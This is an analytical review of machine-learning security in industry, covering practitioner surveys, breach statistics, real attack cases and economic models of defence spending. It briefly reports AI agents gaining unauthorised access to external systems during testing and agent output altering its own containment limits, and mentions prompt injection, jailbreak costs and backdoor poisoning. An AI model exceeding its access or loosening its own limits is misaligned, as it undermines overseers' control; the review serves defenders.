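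Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, presumably by counting three government bodies that didn't answer properly.) Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning toolkits had already been tested against attacks. Ten organisations rented their models from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness.

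The sample probably makes industry look better prepared than it was. Siva Kumar and colleagues chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Of these, 22 were in fields such as finance and cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed individual practitioners online. Of 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire, 94 finished it, and the results cover the 83 who weren't students. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of four kinds of attack, even though the questionnaire explained each one. People who rated security as more important did not know noticeably more about it (correlation 0.07). Knowledge of security was more strongly correlated with years of machine learning experience (0.36).

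People who complete an unpaid questionnaire about security are probably more interested in it than people who don't, as Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge. This suggests that practitioners in general knew even less than the respondents. The introduction also told respondents what the survey was about, which may have encouraged them to call security important.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said their company's checklist for machine learning included performance, and six said it included security. The interviewees often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and one could move from evasion to cryptographic keys in a single sentence. They also tended to think about whole workflows, whereas researchers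 think about single models. The study covers only small firms because two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

The same group then asked how often attacks happen. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems at least once. Their descriptions reduce that figure considerably:

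- Five described attacks on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described other ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power.
- Nine gave too little detail to classify.

Two of the five concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the other three reported that a partner company's staff, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. So three of the 139 respondents (2%) described an apparently deliberate attack on a model. Even if all nine unclear answers referred to such attacks, the share would be 9%.

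This count may leave out routine probing, because a company that sees it every day may not think of it as an incident. In answer to a different question, one respondent described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse models, and then shared what they learned.

Grosse and colleagues found no link between a company's size and whether it had experienced a circumvention. Respondents who had experienced or expected one reported more defences. About half rated the chance of an attack in the next year as low or very low. Many had specific reasons, for instance that no outsider could access their training data.

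Professional background may also affect how concerned people are about attacks on models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But the survey covered only 12 people, some of them recruited at a 2023 security conference.

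### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) probably has the most representative sample of the recent surveys. It aims to represent businesses of every size, while many others leave out the small firms that make up most of the population, according to the government's technical report on the 2025 edition. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, about a third of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had security practices for the associated risks, and a third had no plans to introduce any. The 24% may understate the share of actual users that take precautions, because firms that are only considering AI have little to secure yet. But these practices could be as simple as a rule about what staff may paste into a chatbot.

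IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute carries out, covers attacks on AI systems directly. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that another 8% didn't know whether they had. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the share that had suffered one at more than 20%, and *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) put it at 21%. Attacks may well have become more common, but the two groups from 2025 also add up to 21%, so better detection alone could explain the rise if most of the organisations that didn't know had in fact been breached.

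According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind. The 21% is therefore a share of breached companies, and the share of all companies is presumably much lower.

The most useful result for a defender concerns access control. Joos (2026) reports that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident lacked adequate access controls for their AI systems. That figure means little without knowing how many companies lack them in general. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* supplies this, stating that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data at all. Together, the figures imply the following rates of AI-related breaches for companies without and with controls:

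$$\frac{0.21\times 0.92}{0.60}\approx 32\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.21\times 0.08}{0.40}\approx 4\%$$

By this estimate, companies without access controls had about eight times the rate of AI-related breaches. The true difference is probably smaller. Some companies in the 40% may have had controls that they judged inadequate after a breach, and the calculation counts their breaches among companies without controls. Companies that control access also tend to do other things well, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is large, and it is consistent with the scans that found many AI servers without a login.

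Large organisations report more precautions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the World Economic Forum in which 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. AB magazine reports that the share nearly doubled in the 2026 edition, which had 804 respondents from 92 countries. The respondents were mostly senior executives and security leaders, so the results aren't comparable with those for the typical UK business. An assessment could be anything from a supplier questionnaire to weeks of red teaming.

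### Sponsors, definitions and spending

Surveys by companies that sell security or governance products and advice give much higher figures. Kroll reports that 76% of businesses had a security incident involving AI applications or models within two years. In a survey for the software company AvePoint, almost nine in ten organisations had an AI-related breach within a year, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Business Today (2026) cites a survey by Sprinto in which nearly one in three had a major AI-related incident within a year.

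These rates can't all measure the same thing. An "AI-related" incident may be an attack on a model or an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. Sponsors benefit from a broad definition because a frightening figure helps sell their products. IBM sells security products too, but its study at least separates attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI.

Other surveys measure only attacks in which the attacker used AI. According to FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected such attacks. Most of these attacks, such as phishing with machine-written messages, would be possible against a company with no models of its own, so they provide no evidence about whether companies need robust models.

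In most of these surveys, companies express more concern about AI security than they act on. All the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed called it important, but only about a fifth would assign staff to it. In the SANS survey, 95% of leaders believed that attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had shifted towards defending against it. Neglect may explain part of this gap, but companies with limited budgets may also be reasonably putting more urgent problems first. One of Siva Kumar and colleagues' interviewees suggested this by naming phishing and malware as the top threats. The figures cover staff, policies and controls, but not how much companies spend on securing models.

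### What happened to deployed systems

Accounts of actual attacks avoid some of these problems because readers can check what happened. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The table lists five of these cases, along with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that they discuss separately.

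| Case | Who acted | Was harm intended? | What would have helped, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Outsiders who reported the weakness | No | A more robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders who reported the weakness | No | Nothing in particular, as the rest of the system still worked |
| Leaked face-recognition data and code | Outsiders who reported an exposed server | No | Mainly ordinary security |
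| Copied translation model | Academics | No | Nothing |
| Face checks at a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Yes | Registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Tay chatbot | Twitter users | Yes | Human review of new training data |

The first four cases involve no known malicious attacker, so they show that an attack was possible but not that criminals were attempting one.

The Cylance case is the best argument for a robust model, and the company reportedly included one in its fix. Attackers had a reason to copy the researchers, since malware that gets past a detector is worth money.

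The face-recognition company had misconfigured a web service, so anyone could obtain its training data and code, which would have given an attacker white-box access. Raff and colleagues think a robust model should be part of the response to such a leak, but only as a second line of defence. Correct configuration would have prevented the exposure. They add that the company could have kept its original data offline and used a watermarked copy for daily work, which would help identify a thief.

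Academics copied the translation model for a single pair of languages. A commercial service handles more than 100 languages, and Raff and colleagues calculate that copying every pair would require repeating the work over 5,000 times. They conclude that a thief might as well build a translation system from scratch. This is convincing if the thief is a competitor who wants the whole product, but less convincing if the thief only wants to search the copy for weaknesses, as Lohn feared, because one pair of languages might be enough.

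The tax-office fraud was the only one of the eight cases in which criminals are known to have stolen money. They used other people's photographs and faked video to pass an identity check, then issued false invoices and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues blame the decision to rely on face recognition when more dependable identity checks existed. A more robust face-recognition model might have caught some of the fakes, but having an official meet each applicant in person would have made the model unnecessary.

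Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and let it learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their eight cases because people carried out the attack by hand, without an algorithm. That makes sense for a study of sophisticated attacks, but it makes the eight cases a poor guide to how often people attack models by simple means.

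### How ordinary attackers work

Attackers mostly use simple methods rather than the gradient-based attacks that are standard in laboratories, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). In the few recorded attacks on systems in use, people guessed or followed a rule of thumb. Professional red teams also often got in through weaknesses unrelated to the model.

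The team included employees of Meta, Norton and other companies, so it could describe systems that outsiders rarely see. In one case study, the team examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector and found no evidence that attackers had calculated their changes the way researchers do. This is useful evidence from a commercial product, though pages that fooled the detector completely may never have reached the analysts.

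Another case study describes Facebook's defences against spam. Apruzzese and colleagues call the system "invisible" because users may not learn whether it acted, when or why, and any visible effect may come after a long delay. This makes each of an attacker's experiments slower and less informative. By contrast, research papers often assume a single classifier that blocks or allows a post and lets the person posting see the result at once.

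Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an altered input takes attackers fewer resources than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern in common. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many simpler attacks already got past its defences. In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Grosse and colleagues' survey, published in 2022, gives no sign of attacks on anything like that scale.

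Much academic work studies a different situation from the one companies face. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% were about computer vision and 80% used standard benchmarks in their experiments. Few of the results would have applied directly to a company whose fraud model was built from decision trees.

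### Agents and the software around them

Language-model agents have given attackers new reasons to target AI systems, because an agent often holds passwords and can act on its owner's behalf. But some of the largest incidents so far have involved ordinary software. *Governing at Machine Speed* reports that in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into two releases of LiteLLM, a free program that passes requests between applications and language models. LiteLLM was present in about 36% of cloud environments, and the attackers collected credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. A perfectly robust model would not have prevented this, because the attackers did not need to fool a model. Checking new releases before installing them might have helped, as might giving the program access to fewer credentials.

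An agent with too much access can also cause an incident without an outside attacker. Smart Industry's *AI 'governance gap' persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* refers to reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of unauthorised access to external systems during cybersecurity testing. Limiting what the agent can reach would address this more directly than making the model more robust, which would not necessarily prevent it.

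Prompt injection does target the model. In IBM's account of its 2026 results, incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, among the highest for any type of attack on an AI system. The average for all incidents involving AI was $5.33 million, according to Joos. These averages don't show how common prompt injection is, and a few very expensive cases could raise them considerably.

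Defences designed for human users may also work less well for agents. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said that lists of pre-approved commands had made some prompt injections easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. Fogel also described cases in which an agent's own output had changed the limits meant to contain it. Fogel's employer works in AI security and has an interest in the subject, but the explanation about approved commands is plausible, because people who approve commands in advance assume that whoever gives them will mean well, which is not true of a hijacked agent.

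Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that attackers use simple methods still seems right, because anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection without computing gradients. Their related point, that attackers can usually avoid the model altogether, is less certain for agents, because the model itself can give an attacker access to data. A hijacked assistant can forward the whole inbox, whereas a mail filter that makes a mistake delivers one unwanted message.

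IBM's figures don't show how often attackers exploit ordinary weaknesses. Joos concludes that the problem rarely starts with the model, because attackers entered about one in five affected companies through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. But that doesn't explain how they entered the other four-fifths. The LiteLLM case and the missing access controls are better evidence that ordinary weaknesses remain common.

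### More papers on attacks than on defences

If attacking is easier than defending, researchers might be expected to publish more attacks than defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 papers whose main contribution was an attack and 518 whose main contribution was a defence, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also collected 21 other surveys and calculated the ratio for 15 of them. The average was 2.15 attack papers for every defence paper.

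Both figures depend heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, while leaving out the review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.9.

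The average of 2.15 also gives extra weight to surveys that lean heavily towards attacks. A survey with five attack papers per defence paper and another with five defence papers per attack paper would average 2.6, even though the two together could contain equal numbers of each. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or about 1.7 to 1, so the surplus of attack papers seems real but modest.

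Zhang gives several explanations. The most fundamental is that an attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence must work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the model much less useful. Researchers can also find new attacks more easily than new defences, because every new product gives them something new to break. And a university team can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, whereas a defence may require changes to hardware or to a company's production systems.

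Publishing habits also seem to affect the balance between papers on attacks and defences. In Zhang's 16 reviews, the cited papers from security conferences and journals include 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. Those from AI conferences and journals are almost balanced, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. If attack papers were more common only because defence is harder, the balance should be similar in both fields. However, the two fields also study different problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of publishing habits from that of topic.

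A count of papers does not measure effort or cost, because it gives the same weight to a month's work by one student and several years' work by a large team. It can also be misleading. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences in a single paper. Counting papers would suggest that 13 times as much work went into defence as into attack, when the example mainly shows how much easier the attacks were. Attack research is often also part of defence work, since defences need testing.

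In the reviews, the surplus of attack papers grew between 2017 and 2022 as the field matured. This counts against the objection, which Zhang considers, that a young field needs to understand its threats before it can defend against them. Zhang concedes that companies may need help putting existing defences into practice more than they need new ones. Zhang adds that citations in reviews reflect what the reviewers chose to discuss, not everything researchers produced.

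### Attacks and defences that nobody reports

Companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026) describes a poll of 681 European professionals by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems. In the poll, 35% couldn't say whether an AI-powered attack had hit their organisation in the past year. Attacks on a model may be harder still to recognise. Users complain when a spam filter lets spam through, but a backdoor that an attacker has not yet used, or a model that someone has quietly copied, gives them nothing to complain about.

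Companies may also choose not to report the attacks they do notice. In the UK government's survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind in the previous year, but NCC Group notes that this counts only incidents firms could identify and were willing to report. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) likewise says that many attacks on AI systems go unreported or are discovered only after deployment.

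Large collections of incidents also have gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) discusses Verizon's annual breach reports, which rely on reported and investigated cases from a group of contributors that changes every year. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, confirmed breaches in finance and insurance rose from 927 to 1,300, while those attributed to large firms in the sector fell from 117 to 50. Large firms may have become safer, or the drop may reflect the change in contributors.

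The AI Incident Database collects reports from journalists, users and researchers, including reports of harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 of the database's incidents to 47 AI vendors. These incidents are useful for studying what goes wrong with AI products, but they are not a count of attacks.

Defences are also missing from the public record. Zhang notes that companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to explain how, since a description could help attackers and competitors. Researchers who find a weakness have good reason to publish it. One team that reviewed ways of stealing models from phones and other devices knew of no industry defence against several of them. There may have been none, or companies may simply not have described them. The published literature therefore probably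 understates how much work companies put into defence, and perhaps how well some of it succeeds.

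## Models of when the extra effort is worth its cost

A company that can't count the attacks on its models still has to decide how much to spend on resisting them. Several researchers have modeled this decision mathematically. Their formulas show which quantities matter most and how easily a change in one of them reverses the answer, but they can't replace the missing counts.

### A break-even rule

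Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors under an ordinary model and a robust one. The ordinary model is right on a share $A$ of ordinary inputs, and the robust model on a smaller share, $A-z$. Attacks make up a share $p$ of all inputs. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The average cost per input is then

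$$\text{ordinary model:}\quad c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust model:}\quad c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Their later equations contain two slips, a missing $z$ and a wrong sign, but these starting expressions are sound. Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust model costs less when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through additional mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition simplifies to

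$$z < pA$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Few robust models lose so little. Those in Bunzel's comparison lost an average of 7.6 points on small photographs, which would be worthwhile only if at least about 8% of inputs were attacks.

Raff and colleagues' rule implies that a robust model is most useful when the ordinary one is most accurate, since the tolerable loss $pA$ grows with the ordinary model's accuracy $A$, but they write the opposite. An attacker can cause fewer new errors in a model that is already often wrong.

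The rule so far leaves out the cost of training. If the robust model's extra training adds $D$ to the cost of each prediction, and every error costs $c$, the robust model pays when

$$c > \frac{D}{pA-z}$$

Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at up to $100,000. Suppose that robust training costs ten times as much and that the company retrains every quarter. The additional $900,000 per quarter, spread over a million predictions a day, comes to about one cent per prediction. With $D$ at one cent and an accuracy loss of 0.5 points, the robust model is worth having only if an error costs more than $2.22. With a loss of 0.9 points, an error has to cost more than $20. With a loss of 0.95 points or more, the robust model isn't worth having, however much an error costs.

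### When an attack costs more than a mistake

A bank's losses show why the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If a model wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer, the customer may repay it, or a court may order repayment. A fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. Raff and colleagues use this example themselves and accept that the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the largest tolerable loss of accuracy is

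$$z_{\max} = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

The table gives this loss in percentage points for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate, leaving out the cost of training.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

As long as attacks are rare, whether a robust model is worth the extra effort depends almost entirely on the product $kp$, where $k$ is the loss from an attack relative to the loss from an honest mistake and $p$ is the fraction of cases that are attacks. A bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an honest mistake could accept a typical robust model even if only one application in a thousand were an attack.

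The advice against robust models for most companies therefore depends on what those companies assume about $k$ and $p$. Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker's knowledge, and say that they chose the values by judgement. In five combinations they set $p$ to about zero and conclude that the expected loss is also about zero, although they rate the cost of an attack as high or large in four of the five. The product of a very small number and a very large one can be small or large, so the conclusion needs actual figures.

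In other respects, the analysis favored robust models. It assumed that they classify attacked inputs as accurately as ordinary ones, but the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is right on 93.6% of ordinary images and only 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of ordinary images. Under the original assumption, if errors on attacked and ordinary inputs do equal harm, the robust model is the better choice once 5.9% of inputs are attacks. With its measured accuracy on attacked images, that threshold rises to 7.3%. If an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the threshold falls to 0.08%.

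They also assumed that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. If only a third succeeded, roughly the rate they report for attackers with imperfect knowledge, the tolerable loss in the first example would fall from 0.95 points to 0.28.

For a mail provider, $k$ may be below 1, because sending a customer's job offer to the junk folder is worse than delivering an advertisement. Suppose that 10% of messages are disguised spam and that letting one through does a tenth as much harm as an ordinary error. A robust filter is then worth using only if it lowers accuracy by less than about one point, compared with 9.5 points if the harms were equal. A convincing phishing message could do the customer far more harm, so the provider might need a separate, more robust model for those.

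### Attackers choose where to attack

The share of inputs that are attacks, $p$, can change with the model a company uses. Attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed, so $p$ may rise if the company replaces a robust model with a weak one. A low $p$ can also mean that attackers currently have easier methods available. Raff and colleagues mention hospitals, where criminals mostly use ransomware because it takes less effort than fooling a fraud-detection model.

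They expect the calculation to change as companies fix ordinary weaknesses and attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest option, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They already recommend robustness for banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models are built into other firms' products. These organisations should list their models, work out which attacks are plausible for each, and harden the models most at risk, preferably with task-specific defences, which can be stronger and cost less.

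A company can estimate its current attack rate, $p$, by having people check a random sample of predictions. If a robust model would lose five points of accuracy and attacks cost 100 times as much as errors, the robust model is worth using once $p$ exceeds about 0.056%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the company must check about 5,400 predictions and find no attacks. Many companies can afford this, but the checkers have to be able to recognise attacks, and the result applies only to the period they sampled.

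The rating of poisoning as "unrealistic" needs a similar qualification. Raff and colleagues argue that poisoning is often ineffective and that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to try something else. But Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only 250 documents, so an attacker may not need to change much data. A backdoor also doesn't fit a model that counts attacks one input at a time, because after one successful poisoning the attacker can use the trigger as often as they like.

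"Unrealistic" may still be a fair description for a company that trains only on its own records, but it is too strong for a company that trains on text or labels from strangers. Even in the second case, a robust model may not be the remedy, because training a model to resist altered inputs does little about false labels.

### How much defence each unit of deployment needs

The break-even rule offers a choice between two finished models. A company also decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on monitoring and responding to attacks. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models these two decisions together. If a firm deploys an amount $\alpha$ of AI and spends $d$ on defence, its expected loss is

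$$\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}}_{\text{chance of a breach}}\times\ \underbrace{\lambda\,\alpha\,\theta}_{\text{damage if it happens}}$$

$\theta$ is the capability of the AI system. $\lambda$ measures how much damage a breach does in that firm, which depends on the firm's legal liability and on how well it separates its data, limits permissions and contains intrusions. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access than their controls can safely handle, so damage grows with $\theta$.

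For a firm with no defence, the first unit of spending reduces the expected loss by $\lambda\theta$. If $\lambda\theta$ is 1 or less, that unit costs at least as much as it saves, and the firm should spend nothing. Above this threshold, the firm should keep spending until the next unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens when

$$d = \alpha\left(\sqrt{\lambda\theta}-1\right)$$

Choi sets $\lambda$ to 1 for a firm with the average cost of a data breach in IBM's 2024 figures, so $\lambda$ is 0.71 for retail and 2.00 for healthcare. At a capability of $\theta=2$, a retailer needs $\sqrt{1.42}-1\approx0.19$ units of defence for each unit of deployment, and a healthcare firm needs $\sqrt{4}-1=1$. At $\theta=1$, the retailer falls below the threshold and should spend nothing on defence. Some of the companies without AI security practices may therefore be making a sensible choice.

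The cost of defence also reduces how much AI a firm should deploy. With Choi's illustrative values, both firms would deploy 4 units if there were no risk, but risk lowers the best amount to 2.62 for the retailer and 1.00 for the healthcare firm. A better AI system can also reduce deployment, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. When capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the healthcare firm's best amount falls from 1.50 units to 1.00, because the extra damage from a breach grows faster than the extra productivity. Its profit falls by more than half, so it should keep the old system.

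Better access control changes this result more than additional monitoring. If the healthcare firm cuts its $\lambda$ from 2 to 1 by separating its data and narrowing permissions, its best deployment rises from 1.00 to 2.17 units and its spending on defence falls from 1.00 to 0.90. These figures exclude the cost of the reorganisation, which Choi expects to rise steeply.

The paradox assumes that firms give more capable AI systems more access, and it disappears if they don't. This assumption is untested because no dataset records how much access firms give to systems of different capability. The industry values are also only a ranking, based on the cost of data breaches in general rather than breaches through AI.

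### Finding and repairing every weakness

Choi treats defence as a quantity that a firm buys, whereas *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models it as repeated rounds of testing and repair. There are $N$ possible attacks. In every round, the testers have at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of finding each attack that still works. The defender repairs whatever they find before the next round, and no later update undoes the repair.

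A given attack then survives $t$ rounds with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ attacks survives is at most $N$ times as large. To bring it down to $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. With a million possible attacks, a 0.1% chance of finding each one in a round, and $\delta=1\%$, this is $\ln(100{,}000{,}000)/0.001$, or about 18,400 rounds. An automated system that completed a round every minute would need 13 days. A human team that completed one a day would need 50 years.

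With $\varepsilon$ fixed, a thousand times as many attacks would add only 6,900 rounds, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ would double the total. But a larger set of attacks usually makes each one harder to find, which lowers $\varepsilon$. If each round tests just one of the million attacks, chosen at random, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and finding them all takes 14.4 million rounds on average.

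Repairs that cover more than one attack greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If the million attacks fall into 1,000 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, the average drops to about 7,500 rounds. For example, a defender whose filter blocks a trick in any wording needs to encounter that trick only once, instead of finding and blocking each rewording separately.

Repairs that fail without doing harm only slow the defender down. If half of them fail, the defender needs about twice as many rounds. Repairs that stop working later are worse, because the defender never finishes. If each repaired weakness has a one in 100,000 chance of reopening in any round, about 9,900 of the million attacks will be open at any time in the long run. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further fine-tuning weakened a language model's refusals, so repairs can stop working in practice.

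One proposal is for the developer to keep a growing collection of past attacks and a set of harmless inputs, and to release an update only if it blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless inputs. The harmless inputs rule out the easy solution of blocking everything. Testing each update takes longer as the collection of attacks grows.

The guarantee also changes if new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because a model can read longer texts or use more tools. Each attack is still repaired eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them have been repaired. If one new attack appears per round and testers have a 0.1% chance per round of finding each open attack, an average of 1,000 will be open at any time.

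A company that cuts its testing after launch may leave some weaknesses open forever. If the chance of finding a particular attack in round $t$ falls as $1/t$, the company will eventually find it. But if the chance is $1/t^2$ from the second round on, there is a 50% chance that the company never finds it.

### Making an attack unprofitable

A defender doesn't have to remove every weakness if attackers have better uses for their time. Majumdar and Chavan describe a race to find a single weakness. The defender first chooses how much to invest, and the attacker sees that choice and decides how hard to search. Economists call this kind of model a Stackelberg game.

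The defender finds weaknesses at a rate $m$. If the attacker finds one first, the defender needs time to notice and repair the damage, and does so at a rate $\mu$, so a successful attack lasts $1/\mu$ on average. While it lasts, the attacker gains $v$ per unit of time. An attacker who puts in effort $a$ finds weaknesses at a rate $ra$ and pays $c_A a$. The attacker's expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A\,a$$

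The first small unit of effort earns the attacker $vr/(m\mu)$ and costs $c_A$, and every further unit earns less. The attacker therefore gives up altogether when

$$m\,\mu \ \ge\ \frac{v\,r}{c_A}$$

In the main example, $v$ is 4 and every other parameter is 1. The threshold is 4, the defender's product $m\mu$ is 1, and the attack succeeds half the time. The defender can stop it by doubling both rates or quadrupling either one. If new tools made the attacker twice as productive at half the cost per unit of effort, the threshold would rise to 16.

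Deterrence can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a defender loses 8 per unit of time during an attack, and pays 1.5 to raise the discovery rate by one and 2 to raise the repair rate by one. Doing nothing costs 4.00 in expected losses, and the cheapest investment that deters the attacker costs 3.43. The defender does best by spending 1.40 and accepting a one-in-three chance of a shorter attack, for a total expected cost of 3.03. A company that tolerates some successful attacks may therefore be spending the right amount.

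Faster repair can also be a better investment than finding weaknesses first. In the example with the cheapest attacks, the best plan was to buy no extra testing and make repairs 2.4 times as fast. It cost the defender 4.10 in total, compared with 6.57 for the best plan that could only improve testing. This applies to attacks that earn money for as long as they last, such as a trick for delivering spam, but not to copying a model's weights or an inbox, where the damage is complete before any repair begins.

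Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and no company knows its attackers' $v$, $r$ and $c_A$ precisely. Red-teaming results give a rough idea of the attacker's costs. Timm and colleagues, for example, found a working jailbreak of one model for about $58. The deterrence condition also assumes the attacker knows how good the defence is, but an attacker who wrongly thinks it is weak may attack anyway.

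### Defences that lose their effect

Attackers can respond to a defence by giving up or by looking for ways around it. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this response. The discount is the share of a defence's effectiveness that is lost when the attacker adapts.

Suppose an undefended system has a 20% chance of a breach, and a defence of strength 3 in Bono's formula lowers it to 5.9%. If the attacker adapts and halves the defence's strength, the chance rises by 3.2 points to 9.1%, and the defender must invest twice as much to bring it back to 5.9%. Attackers gain most from adapting to a defence of middling strength. Halving the strength raises the chance of a breach by only 2.4 points if it starts at 0.5, because there is little defence to remove, and by only one point if it starts at 20, because the remaining defence is still strong.

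The standard model of security spending, published by Gordon and Loeb in 2002, treats the threat as fixed and implies that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. According to Bono, an attacker who adapts raises the amount a firm should spend.

Bono also finds that defenders gain a lot from combining what they learn on different systems. If a security team divides its attention among ten systems and nothing it learns on one helps with another, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with a single system. If a tenth of what the team learns on each system carries over to the others, the factor falls to 5.3. If everything carries over, the number of systems makes no difference.

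### Losses that fall on other people

All of these calculations can lead a firm to spend too little if someone else pays for part of the damage. Suppose attackers target one in a thousand of the inputs to a company's model. Each successful attack costs the company 10 times as much as an ordinary error, or 100 times as much if its customers' losses are included. Under the break-even rule, the company should accept a robust model only if it loses less than 0.94 points of accuracy. Including customers' losses raises that limit to 8.6 points. The company would therefore reject a robust model that loses five points, even though adopting it would reduce total losses.

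Choi accounts for outside losses by replacing $\lambda$ with $(1+e)\lambda$, where $e$ is the loss to others per unit of loss to the firm. A firm with $\lambda\theta=0.8$ is below the threshold and spends nothing on defence. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, then $e=1$ and $(1+e)\lambda\theta=1.6$, so the firm ought to buy 0.26 units of defence per unit of deployment.

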